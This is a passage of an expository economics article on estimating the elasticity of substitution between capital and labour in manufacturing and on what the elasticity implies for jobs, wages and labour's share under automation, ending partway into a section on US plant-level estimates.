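# Capital, labour and automation in manufacturing: estimates of the elasticity of substitution below and above one

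## What the elasticity of substitution measures and how it is estimated

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, usually written σ, measures how readily producers swap workers for machines when the relative cost of the two changes. If σ is 0.5, a one per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use half a per cent more capital per worker to make the same output. John Hicks introduced the measure in 1932 and Joan Robinson did so independently in 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Economists have since published thousands of estimates, many of them for manufacturing, but still disagree about whether σ is below one, in which case cheaper machines raise labour's share of income, or above one, in which case they lower it.

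### The definition

A packing plant fills 10,000 boxes a day with 100 workers and 50 machines. Its manager compares the wage, w, with the rental price of capital, r, which is the yearly cost of using a machine: interest, depreciation and taxes, adjusted for changes in the machine's own price. A plant that owns its machines still bears this cost. Wages then rise by 10 per cent while r stays the same, so the manager may fill the same 10,000 boxes with more machines and fewer workers. If the number of machines per worker rises by about 5 per cent, the plant's elasticity of substitution, σ, is roughly 0.5. If it rises by about 13 per cent, σ is roughly 1.25. If every machine needs exactly two operators, the number of machines per worker cannot change and σ is zero.

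The comparison holds output at 10,000 boxes because σ measures only the change in the mix of capital and labour. In practice the plant might also raise its prices and sell fewer boxes, which would eliminate more jobs.

The definition of the elasticity is unambiguous only when there are two inputs. With more than two, economists can define it in many ways, depending on what they hold constant, as Grossman and Oberfield (2022) point out in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*. Treating all machines and buildings as a single input, "capital", avoids this problem, but the resulting σ cannot be used to answer questions such as what happens when robots become cheaper relative to buildings.

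To work with σ, economists usually build it into a production function, a formula that gives the output a firm can get from its inputs. The most common one with an adjustable σ is the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

Y = γ[δK^(−θ) + (1−δ)L^(−θ)]^(−1/θ), with σ = 1/(1+θ)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The parameter γ scales the productivity of both inputs together, δ (between zero and one) sets the weight of capital, and θ governs substitution. "Constant" means σ is the same whether the plant has few or many machines per worker. This assumption is convenient, but economic theory does not require it.

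As θ grows without limit, σ falls to zero and the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as with the machine that needs two operators. As θ approaches zero, σ approaches one and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = γK^δ L^(1−δ). As θ approaches −1, σ goes to infinity, and a machine can replace the same number of workers however many machines the plant already has.

### Why one is the dividing line for income shares

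A firm that wants to produce at the lowest cost adjusts its mix until the last pound spent on machines adds as much output as the last pound spent on wages. In other words, it sets the ratio of the two marginal products (the extra output from one more unit of each input) equal to the ratio of the two prices. For the CES function this gives

w/r = [(1−δ)/δ] (K/L)^(1+θ)

and, solving for the input mix,

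K/L = [δ/(1−δ)]^σ (w/r)^σ

Multiplying both sides by r/w turns the left-hand side into the firm's spending on capital divided by its spending on labour:

rK/wL = [δ/(1−δ)]^σ (w/r)^(σ−1)

For each one per cent rise in the relative wage, the ratio of capital cost to labour cost changes by (σ − 1) per cent. This rule does not depend on the CES form. Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, derive it directly from the definition of σ. Capital per worker rises by σ per cent and each worker costs one per cent more relative to each machine, so spending on capital relative to labour changes by the difference.

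When σ is below one, economists call capital and labour gross complements. A rise in the relative wage then raises labour's share of cost, because firms cut labour relative to capital by a smaller percentage than the relative wage rises. When σ is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes, and the same rise lowers labour's share. When σ is exactly one, as in a Cobb–Douglas function, the fall in relative labour use offsets the wage rise, so the shares don't change with prices.

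Suppose capital accounts for 30 per cent of the combined cost of capital and labour, and labour for 70 per cent. If the rental price of capital, r, falls by 20 per cent and the wage, w, stays the same, the relative wage w/r rises by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The ratio of capital cost to labour cost is initially 30/70, or about 0.429.

- With σ = 0.5, the cost ratio is multiplied by 1.25^(−0.5), or 0.894, and falls to 0.383. Labour's share rises to about 72.3 per cent.
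- With σ = 1.25, it is multiplied by 1.25^0.25, or 1.057, and rises to 0.453. Labour's share falls to about 68.8 per cent.

Firms install about 12 per cent more machines per worker when σ is 0.5, and about 32 per cent more when it is 1.25. Only the larger increase is enough to outweigh the 20 per cent price cut and raise spending on machines relative to wages. Labour's share differs by about three and a half percentage points between the two cases, assuming that technology does not change while prices do. That assumption causes most of the difficulty in estimating σ.

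### How two functions came out of manufacturing data

The Cobb–Douglas function is the older of the two. In the spring of 1927 the economist Paul Douglas, then lecturing at Amherst College, plotted employment, fixed capital and physical output in United States manufacturing for 1899 to 1922 on logarithmic paper. The output curve lay between the other two, a quarter to a third of the way up from the labour curve to the faster-growing capital curve. Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, recalls asking the Amherst mathematician Charles Cobb for a formula that would measure what each input contributed. Cobb suggested one in which the exponents of labour and capital add up to one. They fitted it by least squares and got an exponent of about 0.75 for labour, leaving 0.25 for capital.

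In competitive markets, labour's exponent in such a function should equal its share of income. Figures from the National Bureau of Economic Research put labour's share of value added in manufacturing (sales less the cost of materials) at 74.1 per cent for 1909 to 1919. Douglas thought this matched the estimated exponent almost exactly. Other economists were less impressed. By Douglas's account, Ragnar Frisch and Horst Mendershausen wanted the study thrown in the waste basket.

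The formula was not new. Douglas credited it to the English economist Philip Wicksteed. Biddle (2012) traces it to the Swede Knut Wicksell and says the new contribution of Cobb and Douglas's paper, *A Theory of Production* (1928), was to use the function as the basis of a statistical regression. That regression cannot be used to estimate σ, because it assumes σ = 1. A good fit shows at most that one was not a bad approximation for those years.

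Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow (1961), in *Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency*, estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, rather than assuming its value. For each manufacturing industry, they regressed the logarithm of value added per worker on the logarithm of the wage across nineteen countries, using censuses from 1950 to 1955. Fixed proportions would imply a slope of zero, because output per worker could not respond to wages, and Cobb–Douglas would imply a slope of one. Most of the slopes fell in between. Arrow and his co-authors then derived the production function that gives this log-linear relationship when firms minimise costs. The result was the CES function, with the slope equal to σ. Others had written the function down before, but this paper made it popular.

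Even this founding set of estimates was fragile. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, sets them beside a reworking by Victor Fuchs, who used the same figures but allowed richer and poorer countries different starting levels of productivity. The estimate for dairy products went from 0.72 to 0.90, for knitting mills from 0.79 to 0.95, and for fruit and vegetable canning from 0.86 to 1.09. (Fuchs had put Puerto Rico among the developed countries and Japan among the others, which Nerlove found improbable.)

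### Four ways to estimate σ

The most obvious method is to fit the production function directly to data on output, capital and labour. It works badly, and a standard approximation to the CES function shows why:

ln(Y/L) ≈ ln γ + δ ln(K/L) − ½θδ(1−δ)[ln(K/L)]²

The substitution parameter θ appears only in the last, squared term, which is small unless capital per worker varies a great deal. Nerlove reports a calculation by Richard Nelson for the United States between 1947 and 1960, when capital grew about 3 per cent a year faster than the labour force. Changing σ from 1 to 0.5 alters the predicted growth of output by about a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Nelson concluded that σ hardly matters for short-run growth accounting. Nerlove disagreed for longer periods, but either way σ is hard to estimate with this method, because ordinary errors in measuring the capital stock are far larger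 than that effect.

The 1961 method uses the response of labour demand to wages instead. If firms hire until the marginal product of labour equals the real wage, and returns to scale are constant, the CES function gives

ln(Y/L) = a + σ ln w

Here Y is value added, w is the wage relative to the price of output, a is a constant, and σ is the slope. Behrman (1982), in *Country and Sectoral Variations in Manufacturing Elasticities of Substitution*, chose this equation for a study of seventy countries largely because it needs only value added, employment and wages, which are much more widely available than data on capital and its rate of return.

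Behrman also sets out what can go wrong with it:

- Random errors in the wage figures pull the estimate towards zero. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of true wages, a true σ of 1 shows up as 0.8.
- Differences in the quality of labour pull it towards one. Better-trained workers earn more and produce more, so wages and output per worker rise together even if no firm substitutes anything. If half of each wage gap reflects quality, a true σ of 0.5 shows up as 0.75.
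- Wages may themselves depend on productivity. The equation treats them as given to the firm, and when they are not, the estimate comes out too low.

The labour-demand equation can badly underestimate σ. G. S. Maddala and Joseph Kadane, whose simulations Nerlove reproduces, tested it on artificial data with a true σ of 1.6. The average estimate ranged from 0.58 to 1.36 across five assumptions about the random disturbances. In three of the five it was below one, which would have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that capital and labour were gross complements. Maddala and Kadane recommended regressing the wage on output per worker instead. That gave averages between 1.53 and 2.12, which are too high in most cases but correctly above one.

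The same reasoning applied to capital gives an equation for capital demand:

ln(Y/K) = a′ + σ ln r

with r again measured relative to the price of output. In principle this σ and the one from labour demand are the same number. Phoebus Dhrymes estimated both for United States manufacturing industries, using state data for 1957, and Nerlove's table of the results makes poor reading for anyone who hoped so. For chemicals the labour equation gave 0.31 and the capital equation 1.03. For primary metals the figures were 0.10 and 0.97, and for textiles 0.68 and 1.03. A weakness specific to the capital equation is that r is hard to observe. If a researcher computes it as profit divided by the capital stock, any error in the capital stock enters both sides of the equation and pushes the slope towards one. Other researchers impute r from the price of investment goods and an interest rate, which makes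 the answer depend on how they treat interest.

The remaining approach combines the two and regresses the input mix on relative prices:

ln(K/L) = c + σ ln(w/r)

This is the earlier cost-minimising condition in logarithms. It requires data on all four quantities, but fewer theoretical assumptions than the labour and capital equations. Because it is derived from cost minimisation alone, it still holds if the firm has a monopoly in its product market or returns to scale are not constant. But it shares one assumption with the other two equations, and a theorem from the 1960s showed how much depends on that assumption.

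### Why time series alone cannot reveal σ

All of these equations treat technology as a constant, or at least as something that raises the productivity of capital and labour equally. Suppose instead that it can improve each at its own pace. Write A for the efficiency of capital and B for the efficiency of labour, and replace K and L in the CES function by AK and BL. The relative-price equation gains a term:

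ln(K/L) = c + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln(B/A)

When B/A changes, the demand for capital relative to labour shifts even if prices do not, unless σ is one. This shift is called biased technical change. Nobody observes A or B, so a regression of the input mix on prices alone leaves the B/A term in the error. The error is very likely to be correlated with prices, because a technology that shifts firms towards machines will also affect wages.

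To see how serious this problem is, suppose that over several decades the relative wage rises by 2 per cent a year and capital per worker by 2.5 per cent. Every row of the table fits these figures exactly.

| σ | Yearly growth of labour's efficiency relative to capital's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 4.5% |
| 1.25 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.5% |

The same data imply a σ of 1.25 if technical change was unbiased, and 0.5 if labour's efficiency grew 3 per cent a year faster than capital's. The data cannot show which assumption is correct. They rule out a σ of exactly one with this kind of technical change, but only if δ, the weight of capital, is constant.

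Output data do not identify σ either. Under constant returns and competitive pricing, each year provides two independent equations, the production function and the condition that labour earns its marginal product. (The matching condition for capital follows from these two.) Each year also adds two unknowns, that year's A and B. For almost any σ, the equations can be solved exactly for A and B in every year, so a longer series does not narrow the choice of σ.

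Peter Diamond and Daniel McFadden circulated the general result in 1965 as an "impossibility theorem", and published it with Miguel Rodríguez in 1978. The result does not rely on the CES form. Stewart and Li's *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?* quotes the 1978 paper's statement that the same series could have come from a different production function with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias at the observed points". Grossman and Oberfield compare the difficulty to estimating a demand curve from market prices and quantities. If supply and demand both shift, the observed points trace neither curve.

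One solution is to make an assumption about technological change. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu observe in *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018) that a large literature assumed there was no bias. A milder assumption is that the bias grows at a steady rate, so that a time trend in the regression stands in for ln(B/A). The choice affects the estimate of σ. Oberfield and Raval note that in 1976 Ernst Berndt assumed neutral change and found a σ of one in United States time series, while later work that allowed for bias put it between 0.5 and 0.9.

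Grossman and Oberfield argue that the trend solves the problem only by assumption, and that nobody can test the assumption without already knowing σ. They add that the trend may absorb the slow movements in wages and capital, so that the regression captures only how firms react to temporary price changes. Firms adjust less in the short run than in the long run, so the estimate of σ would be too low.

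A more ambitious version of the same strategy estimates the production function and the demand equations for both inputs together. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, use simulations of this method to dispute the received view that σ and the bias cannot both be recovered. The simulations show only that the method works when its assumptions are true, and real technology may not follow the path a researcher assumes. Stewart and Li applied the approach to Canadian data for 1961 to 2012, using consistent accounts from a single statistical agency and allowing each input's efficiency to follow a flexible path. Several quite different sets of parameters fitted the data about equally well, so the method could not pin down σ. Stewart and Li concluded that their results reflected the impossibility theorem.

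The other solution is to find price changes that have nothing to do with technology, which are rare in whole economies but occur in local labour markets. Oberfield and Raval compare American manufacturing plants in places where wages differ for outside reasons such as climate. People accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant, and the weather does not change what machines can do. If plants use more capital per worker where wages are higher for such reasons, the difference reflects substitution. This seems to me to avoid the problem raised by the theorem, provided that the outside reasons really are unrelated to the plants' technology.

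This approach estimates σ for a plant, and the σ of a whole sector can be different. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy in which every plant uses capital and labour in fixed proportions, with no substitution between them, can behave in the aggregate like a Cobb–Douglas function, which has a σ of one.

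## What the elasticity predicts about jobs, wages and labour's share

The threshold at σ = 1 applies to labour's share of income, not to jobs or wages. When machines get cheaper, an industry can shed workers even if σ is 0.5, or take on workers even if σ is 1.25. Wages have their own thresholds, which range from 0.3 to 3. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, argue that automation mostly does not work through σ.

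### Jobs in an industry

The manager of the packing plant kept output at 10,000 boxes while replacing workers with machines. We now assume that output can change too, and that the rental price of capital, r, falls by one per cent for every plant in the industry while the wage stays the same.

If the cost of machines falls by 1 per cent relative to wages and output is unchanged, machines per worker rise by σ per cent. One per cent more capital raises output by s_K per cent, where s_K is capital's share of the combined cost of capital and labour, and 1 per cent less labour lowers output by (1 − s_K) per cent. To keep output unchanged, capital must therefore rise by (1 − s_K)σ per cent and labour must fall by s_K σ per cent.

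Meanwhile boxes have become cheaper to make. Capital accounts for a fraction s_K of the cost, so the cost of a box falls by s_K per cent, and competing plants pass the saving on to customers. If η is the industry demand elasticity, sales rise by η s_K per cent. Under constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output), employment rises by the same percentage. Adding the two effects gives

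percentage change in employment = s_K(σ − η) × percentage change in r

Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, ranks this rule and the matching rule for wages among the most important results in the theory of labour demand. Since r is falling, employment rises when η exceeds σ and falls when σ exceeds η, whether σ is above or below one.

If s_K = 0.3, η = 0.8 and r falls by 20 per cent, employment rises by about 2 per cent when σ = 0.5 and falls by about 3 per cent when σ = 1.25. But if η were 1.5, perhaps because the industry competes with imports, employment would rise in both cases, and if η were 0.3 it would fall in both.

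The rule treats s_K as a constant, which is exact only when σ is one. *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* traces this error to Hicks's original formula and to later derivations. The error hardly matters for a 20 per cent price fall, but it does for a 90 per cent fall. With σ = 0.5, the rule then predicts 23 per cent more jobs, but a CES industry would add only 15 per cent, because capital's share of cost shrinks as the price falls. With σ = 1.25, the share grows, and the industry loses 31 per cent of its jobs rather than the 27 per cent the rule predicts.

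If the wage rises by one per cent, employment falls by s_K σ + (1 − s_K)η per cent, which Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, calls the fundamental law of factor demand. Both terms cut jobs, so a higher σ always means a larger fall in employment. By contrast, when machines get cheaper, the two terms have opposite signs.

The first term of that law, s_K σ, is the response at constant output. Economists have estimated it many times, and Hamermesh's survey puts it between 0.15 and 0.5. If capital's share is 0.3, that range implies a σ between 0.5 and about 1.7, so the labour-demand literature he surveyed did not settle whether σ is above or below one either.

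The relevant demand elasticity also depends on who gets the cheaper machines. Suppose one packing plant gets the 20 per cent discount and its rivals do not. The relevant elasticity is then the plant's own, ε, which is much larger than η because customers can switch suppliers. If ε is 4 and σ is 1.25, the plant's employment rises by about 20 per cent. If every plant gets the same discount, industry employment falls by 3 per cent. In the literature review *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) warns against inferring aggregate effects from comparisons between firms, since much of an adopting firm's growth comes from sales its competitors lose. The same caution applies to measured employment effects, such as those of Chinese automation machinery or of equipment tax breaks in the United States.

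### Wages when there are two inputs

The employment rule assumes that plants can hire as many people as they want at a given wage. This is reasonable for one industry. In a whole economy with a roughly fixed workforce, wages adjust more than employment, so the main question is how more capital affects pay.

With two inputs, constant returns and competitive markets, the answer is that more capital never lowers the wage. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give a short proof. Under constant returns, paying each input its marginal product uses up the whole of output:

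K × MPK + L × MPL = Y

Adding one machine raises output by the marginal product of capital, and the owner of the new machine receives all of that increase. The extra machine also lowers the marginal product of the existing machines, so their owners earn less. The income they lose goes to workers, the only other recipients. The wage therefore rises unless the elasticity of substitution, σ, is infinite, in which case capital has no diminishing returns and the wage stays the same.

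How much workers gain from additional capital depends on σ. One per cent more capital raises the wage by s_K/σ per cent and output by s_K per cent. Labour's share therefore rises if σ is below one, because the wage grows faster than output, and falls if σ is above one, although workers are still better off.

Acemoglu and Restrepo derive the same formula for capital-augmenting technology, which makes each machine more productive. They also derive one for labour-augmenting technology, which makes each worker the equivalent of more workers. A one per cent rise in labour efficiency changes the wage by (1 − s_K/σ) per cent, so the wage falls only if σ is below the capital share, s_K. In that case the workers' extra capacity is of little use without more machines, and competition for machines drives the wage down. With a capital share of 0.3 to 0.4 and σ between 0.5 and 1, labour-augmenting progress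 raises wages.

The table applies these formulas to a 10 per cent improvement, starting from a labour share of 70 per cent. The figures are first-order approximations.

| Improvement | σ | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more effective capital | 0.5 | +3% | +6.0% | 72.1% |
| 10% more effective capital | 1.25 | +3% | +2.4% | 69.6% |
| 10% more effective labour | 0.5 | +7% | +4.0% | 67.9% |
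| 10% more effective labour | 1.25 | +7% | +7.6% | 70.4% |

Wages rise in every row and labour's share falls in two of them. Even the direction of the change in labour's share depends on more than σ. With σ at 0.5, the share rises when capital becomes more productive and falls when labour does.

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Data show that this relative price has fallen. Some groups can still lose when the average rises, but Caselli and Manning also find it unlikely that all workers' wages would fall.

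The main weakness is the assumption that the production function does not change as capital grows. Acemoglu (2025) cites research going back to the 1960s in which more capital often leads firms to adopt more capital-intensive techniques, which can hurt workers.

Trammell and Korinek also construct an example in which better machines lower wages. One sector uses only robots, and another uses workers with equipment. Improving the robots draws capital out of the sector that employs people, which leaves each worker with less equipment. If equipment earns a third of income in that sector, wages rise only if workers' efficiency grows more than half as fast as the robots'. The example is consistent with the proof that adding capital does not lower the wage when robot efficiency is fixed, because improving the robots changes how the economy uses the capital it already has.

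### When automation capital is a separate input

Instead of treating all capital as one input, some economists split off automation capital, meaning machines that take over tasks workers did. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, does this for artificial intelligence, with a production function that in the notation used so far is

Y = K^α [L^(−θ) + (φM)^(−θ)]^(−(1−α)/θ)

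K is now ordinary capital, M is automation capital, φ is the productivity of automation capital and α is ordinary capital's share of income. The elasticity of substitution between labour and automation capital is σ_M = 1/(1+θ), whereas the σ of the previous pages is the elasticity between labour and capital as a whole.

Let s_M be automation capital's share of what it and labour earn together. Holding ordinary capital and hours fixed, one per cent more automation capital has these effects:

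- output rises by (1 − α)s_M per cent;
- labour's share changes by −(1 − 1/σ_M)s_M per cent;
- the wage changes by (1/σ_M − α)s_M per cent.

The wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker, so the last line is the sum of the other two. More automation capital lowers labour's share whenever σ_M is above one, but it lowers the wage only when σ_M is above 1/α, which is about 3 for Yango's α of 0.33. Between those two values, it raises the wage and lowers labour's share. Yango's model economy is in this range, with σ_M = 2 and s_M = 0.206. A 10 per cent increase in automation capital there raises output by about 1.4 per cent and the wage by 0.35 per cent, and reduces labour's share by about 1 per cent.

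The wage can fall here, though it could not with two inputs. If σ_M is very high, adding robots is like adding workers, so the same ordinary capital has to equip a larger workforce. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same skills as the native population, whose arrival leaves wages unchanged once the capital needed to equip them has accumulated. This suggests that Yango's wage threshold applies to the period before ordinary capital catches up.

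Yango describes the threshold as well above existing estimates. But those estimates, which run from about 0.4 to 1.3, are for capital in general, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates of σ_M are scarce. A machine built to do a worker's job may be a better substitute for the worker than a building is.

The other problem is that the figure of 3 depends on the elasticity between ordinary capital and the bundle of labour and automation capital, which the production function above sets to one. In Yango's more general version, the wage threshold equals that elasticity divided by ordinary capital's share. The threshold is 2.4 at an elasticity of 0.8 and about 1.5 at 0.5, in which case Yango's own σ_M of 2 would mean falling wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo place most capital–labour estimates between 0.5 and 1, so the lower thresholds are plausible.

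The labour-share threshold also moves. In the more general version with an elasticity of 0.5, automation capital lowers labour's share once σ_M exceeds about 0.75, because ordinary capital becomes scarce relative to everything else and its owners take a larger part of income. An elasticity of one is therefore the exact threshold for income shares only when there are two inputs or when the remaining elasticity is one.

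### Automation as the transfer of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo describe automation as moving tasks from workers to machines. They think the account so far, in which firms buy more machines when machines get cheaper or better, misdescribes it. In their sense, a packing plant automates when it buys a robot to stack pallets that people used to stack by hand, but not when it replaces its sealing machine with a faster one, because a machine already did that task. They call the consequence for workers the displacement effect.

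They object that the older approach makes predictions that look wrong. If automation were capital-augmenting, it would never reduce wages, and with σ below one it would raise labour's share. If it were labour-augmenting, it would lower labour's share when σ is below one, but it would reduce wages only if σ were implausibly small. They cite their own work on industrial robots in the United States, which found negative effects on local employment and wages.

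In their model, output comes from combining a continuum of tasks, indexed from 0 to 1. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ, measures how readily buyers or firms shift towards tasks that become cheaper. Within any single task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so whichever is cheaper does all of it. But machines are technically able to do only the tasks up to some point I, and workers do the rest. Automation is an increase in I.

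If a machine is equally productive in every automated task, and a worker in every remaining one, labour's share of income is

s_L = 1 / (1 + [I/(1−I)]^(1/λ) × [a_K K/(a_L L)]^((λ−1)/λ))

where a_K and a_L are the productivities of machines and workers. For a given I this is an ordinary CES economy, and its σ is λ. A fall in the rental price, more capital or better machines all work through the second bracket, whose effect changes direction at λ = 1. Automation works through the first bracket. A higher I raises it whatever λ is, so labour's share falls.

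When λ = 1, the second bracket equals one and labour's share is 1 − I. If machines do 30 per cent of tasks, workers receive 70 per cent of income, however cheap or plentiful machines become. If engineers then find a way to automate another 5 per cent of tasks, labour's share falls to 65 per cent, whereas an economist who knew only that σ = 1 would have predicted no change.

When λ is not one, there is also a price effect, because the newly automated tasks get cheaper. Restrepo's formula for a firm or industry that faces given wages implies that this effect is small. If machines do the transferred tasks for 20 per cent less than workers did, labour's share falls from 70 per cent to about 65.4 per cent with λ = 0.5, and to about 64.8 per cent with λ = 1.25. The displacement effect outweighs the price effect for every value of λ.

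#### What happens to pay

Displacement is only half of what automation does to wages. Automating a task is worthwhile only if it saves money, and the saving raises output and with it the demand for labour in the remaining tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. With capital and labour in fixed supply,

percentage change in the wage = (1/λ) × (percentage change in output − percentage of labour's tasks lost)

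In the example with λ = 1, workers' share of tasks falls from 70 to 65 per cent, so output has to rise by 7.7 per cent to keep the wage from falling. The gain in output is roughly the share of tasks transferred multiplied by the proportional cost saving. If machines do those tasks for 20 per cent less than workers on average over the changeover, output rises by only about 1.1 per cent and the wage falls by about 6 per cent. To keep the wage from falling, machines would have to do the tasks for less than a quarter of what workers cost.

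The technologies most likely to reduce wages are therefore mediocre ones, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so". They are good enough for firms to adopt but not good enough to raise output much. In a numerical example with λ = 0.7 and machines and workers equally productive in all tasks, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that displacement outweighs the productivity gains, and wages fall, whenever the capital stock is between 2 and 6.5 times annual output. Below 2, capital is too scarce for automation to be profitable. Above 6.5, capital is so abundant that automating tasks brings large savings. They put the ratio for the United States at about 3.

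The wage loss in this example depends on the capital stock staying fixed. Automation raises the return on capital, which encourages investment. If investment continues until the rental price is back at its old level, the 6 per cent wage loss in the λ = 1 example becomes a gain of about 2.5 per cent. Restrepo states the general result that, with constant returns, competition and a fully elastic supply of capital, average wages rise by enough to absorb the whole productivity gain. Workers whose tasks the machines took and who cannot easily move to other work still lose.

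A falling labour share is a poor predictor of falling pay. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that, under competition and constant returns, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, automation that reduces it raises the average wage. They estimate that it was above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, and that the fall in the American labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

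The theorem is sound, but the estimates are much weaker. For the United States, Autor and Kausik find that a one per cent fall in labour's share raises the wage by 2.4 per cent, which implies that output rises by about 3.4 per cent. In the task model with λ = 1, a gain that large requires machines to do the transferred tasks at less than a hundredth of the cost of workers. The estimated wage gain is so large because their calculation lets the weights on capital and labour shift while treating a dollar of capital and an hour of work as comparable units. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars would reverse the estimate's sign. The estimates are therefore little evidence of whether actual automation has been brilliant or so-so.

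#### What happens to jobs in the industry

The employment rule needs an extra term. In Restrepo's version, a firm or industry that automates changes its employment by

(demand elasticity − λ) × cost saving − percentage of labour's tasks lost

The bracketed term is the earlier comparison of η with σ. If η = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, and 5 per cent of all tasks again move to machines that are 20 per cent cheaper, unit costs fall by about one per cent. The bracketed term then adds only 0.3 per cent to employment, while workers lose 7.1 per cent of their tasks, so employment falls by almost 7 per cent. With the same two elasticities, a 20 per cent fall in the price of existing machines raised employment by 2 per cent. The automating industry would keep its workforce only if η were around 7, which is plausible for a single plant taking sales from its rivals but hardly for an industry.

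#### What σ still governs

In the task model, the elasticity of substitution, σ, still governs the response to improvements in machines that already do a task, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the deepening of automation. The faster sealing machine raises wages for any finite σ. It raises labour's share if σ is below one and lowers it if σ is above one.

The elasticity (σ) also determines how labour's share changes after automation displaces workers. The extra investment that automation attracts raises labour's share if σ is below one, partly reversing the initial fall, and lowers it further if σ is above one. Acemoglu and Restrepo use this to question Thomas Piketty's account, in which capital accumulation itself caused the decline in labour's share. They argue that rapid accumulation can coincide with a falling labour share even when σ is below one, because automation causes both.

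Besides σ, the long-run path depends on whether new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines. These tasks raise labour's share, and in this model the share stays constant over the long run only if new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

### Whether a high σ can stand in for displacement

If robots have been replacing workers and labour's share has fallen, someone who prefers the simpler CES function could reply that a σ above one is enough to explain both.

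Up to a point this works, and Restrepo's own formula shows why. Some tasks are on the margin: a machine that can do them exists, but workers are still slightly cheaper. When wages rise, firms hand those tasks over. If a one per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital shrinks labour's set of tasks by m per cent, the elasticity of substitution for the firm is

σ = λ + m/s_K

With λ = 0.5 and s_K = 0.3, an m of only 0.225 raises σ to 1.25. So σ can be above one even if tasks are strong complements, and an estimate of σ already includes displacement that prices cause. A high σ accurately describes a firm choosing among machines it could have bought last year.

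The elasticity does not predict labour's share accurately when the machine is new. In the earlier example of an economy with σ = 1, a new technology moved 5 per cent of tasks and labour's share fell from 70 to 65 per cent. Suppose the rental price of capital also fell by 20 per cent over the same years. An economist who attributes the whole change in labour's share to the price fall will calculate a σ of about 2, which fits the past. But if the rental price falls by another 20 per cent and no new technology arrives, the economist will expect labour's share to drop to about 60 per cent, and it will stay at 65. In an industry where a new machine arrives and prices do not move, the economist will expect labour's share to stay the same, and it will fall.

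Martinez reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which some firms' capital can do a wider range of tasks than others'. Aggregate output still follows a CES function, but its parameters depend on the level of automation and how much it varies across firms. There is therefore no reason to expect parameters estimated for one period to hold in the next.

A high σ also gives the wrong prediction for wages. In the two-input CES function, more or better capital cannot lower the wage at any σ, whereas displacing labour from tasks can, at least until the capital stock adjusts. If automation capital is a separate input, the wage can also fall when σ_M is high enough. Yango splits this wage response into a productivity effect and a "displacement effect", and presents them as counterparts of the effects in the task literature. However, Yango's displacement effect is proportional to 1 − 1/σ_M, so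 it becomes a gain for labour when σ_M is below one, whereas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model losing tasks reduces labour's share at every elasticity.

The evidence on robots fits the task model but does not rule out a CES function. Restrepo reports that labour's share fell by 5 percentage points in American industries that went from no robots to ten per thousand workers, and that developments in robotics abroad drove the adoption. A CES function could also produce this fall if robots became cheaper and the elasticity between robots and labour were very high. But a single σ for all capital cannot match both this fall and the studies of how plants respond to wage differences, such as Oberfield and Raval's, which find a σ below one. The best argument for the task model is that it can accommodate both.

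That flexibility makes the model harder to test. When λ is below one, an increase in I changes output and income shares exactly as a rise in the efficiency of labour combined with a fall in the efficiency of capital would. Displacement is thus a form of biased technical change, so the impossibility theorem of Diamond, McFadden and Rodríguez applies to it too. To test the model, researchers need to measure automation directly, for instance by counting robots, tracking imports of computer-controlled machine tools or classifying patents. Restrepo lists better measures of automation among the field's main needs.

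## United States manufacturing plants: 0.3 to 0.5 in a plant, 0.5 to 0.7 for the sector

Some of the strongest evidence that σ is below one comes from comparing American factories in places with high and low wages. Raval (2018), in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, estimated the elasticity within a plant at 0.3 to 0.5. Oberfield and Raval then accounted for customers switching between plants when wages change, and estimated the elasticity for the whole manufacturing sector at 0.5 to 0.7. This adjustment matters as much as the plant estimates, because the sector elasticity can be one or higher even when the plant elasticity is below one.

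### The plants, the wages and the regression

The Census of Manufactures covers every factory in the United States every five years. Raval used the five censuses from 1987 to 2007 and dropped the smallest plants, which mostly have fewer than five employees and report no capital. That left more than 180,000 plants in each census. A plant's labour cost is its wage bill. Its capital cost is its stock of equipment and buildings multiplied by the rental price, r, which combines a real return of 3.5 per cent, depreciation and the effective tax rate on capital, and is the same for every plant in an industry (Oberfield and Raval 2021, *Supplement to "Micro Data and Macro Technology"*).

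Capital's share of cost varies widely among plants in the same industry. In the median industry in 1987, the share at the 90th-percentile plant was 3.6 times the share at the 10th-percentile plant. Plants with an unusually high ratio of capital cost to labour cost tended to still have one ten years later. A Cobb–Douglas function common to the whole industry would give every plant the same capital share.

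If every plant in an industry pays the same r, then only the wage differs between places, and in logarithms the ratio of capital cost to labour cost should follow it with a slope of σ − 1. Raval therefore ran this regression across the plants in a single census:

ln(rK/wL) = c + (σ − 1) ln w + controls

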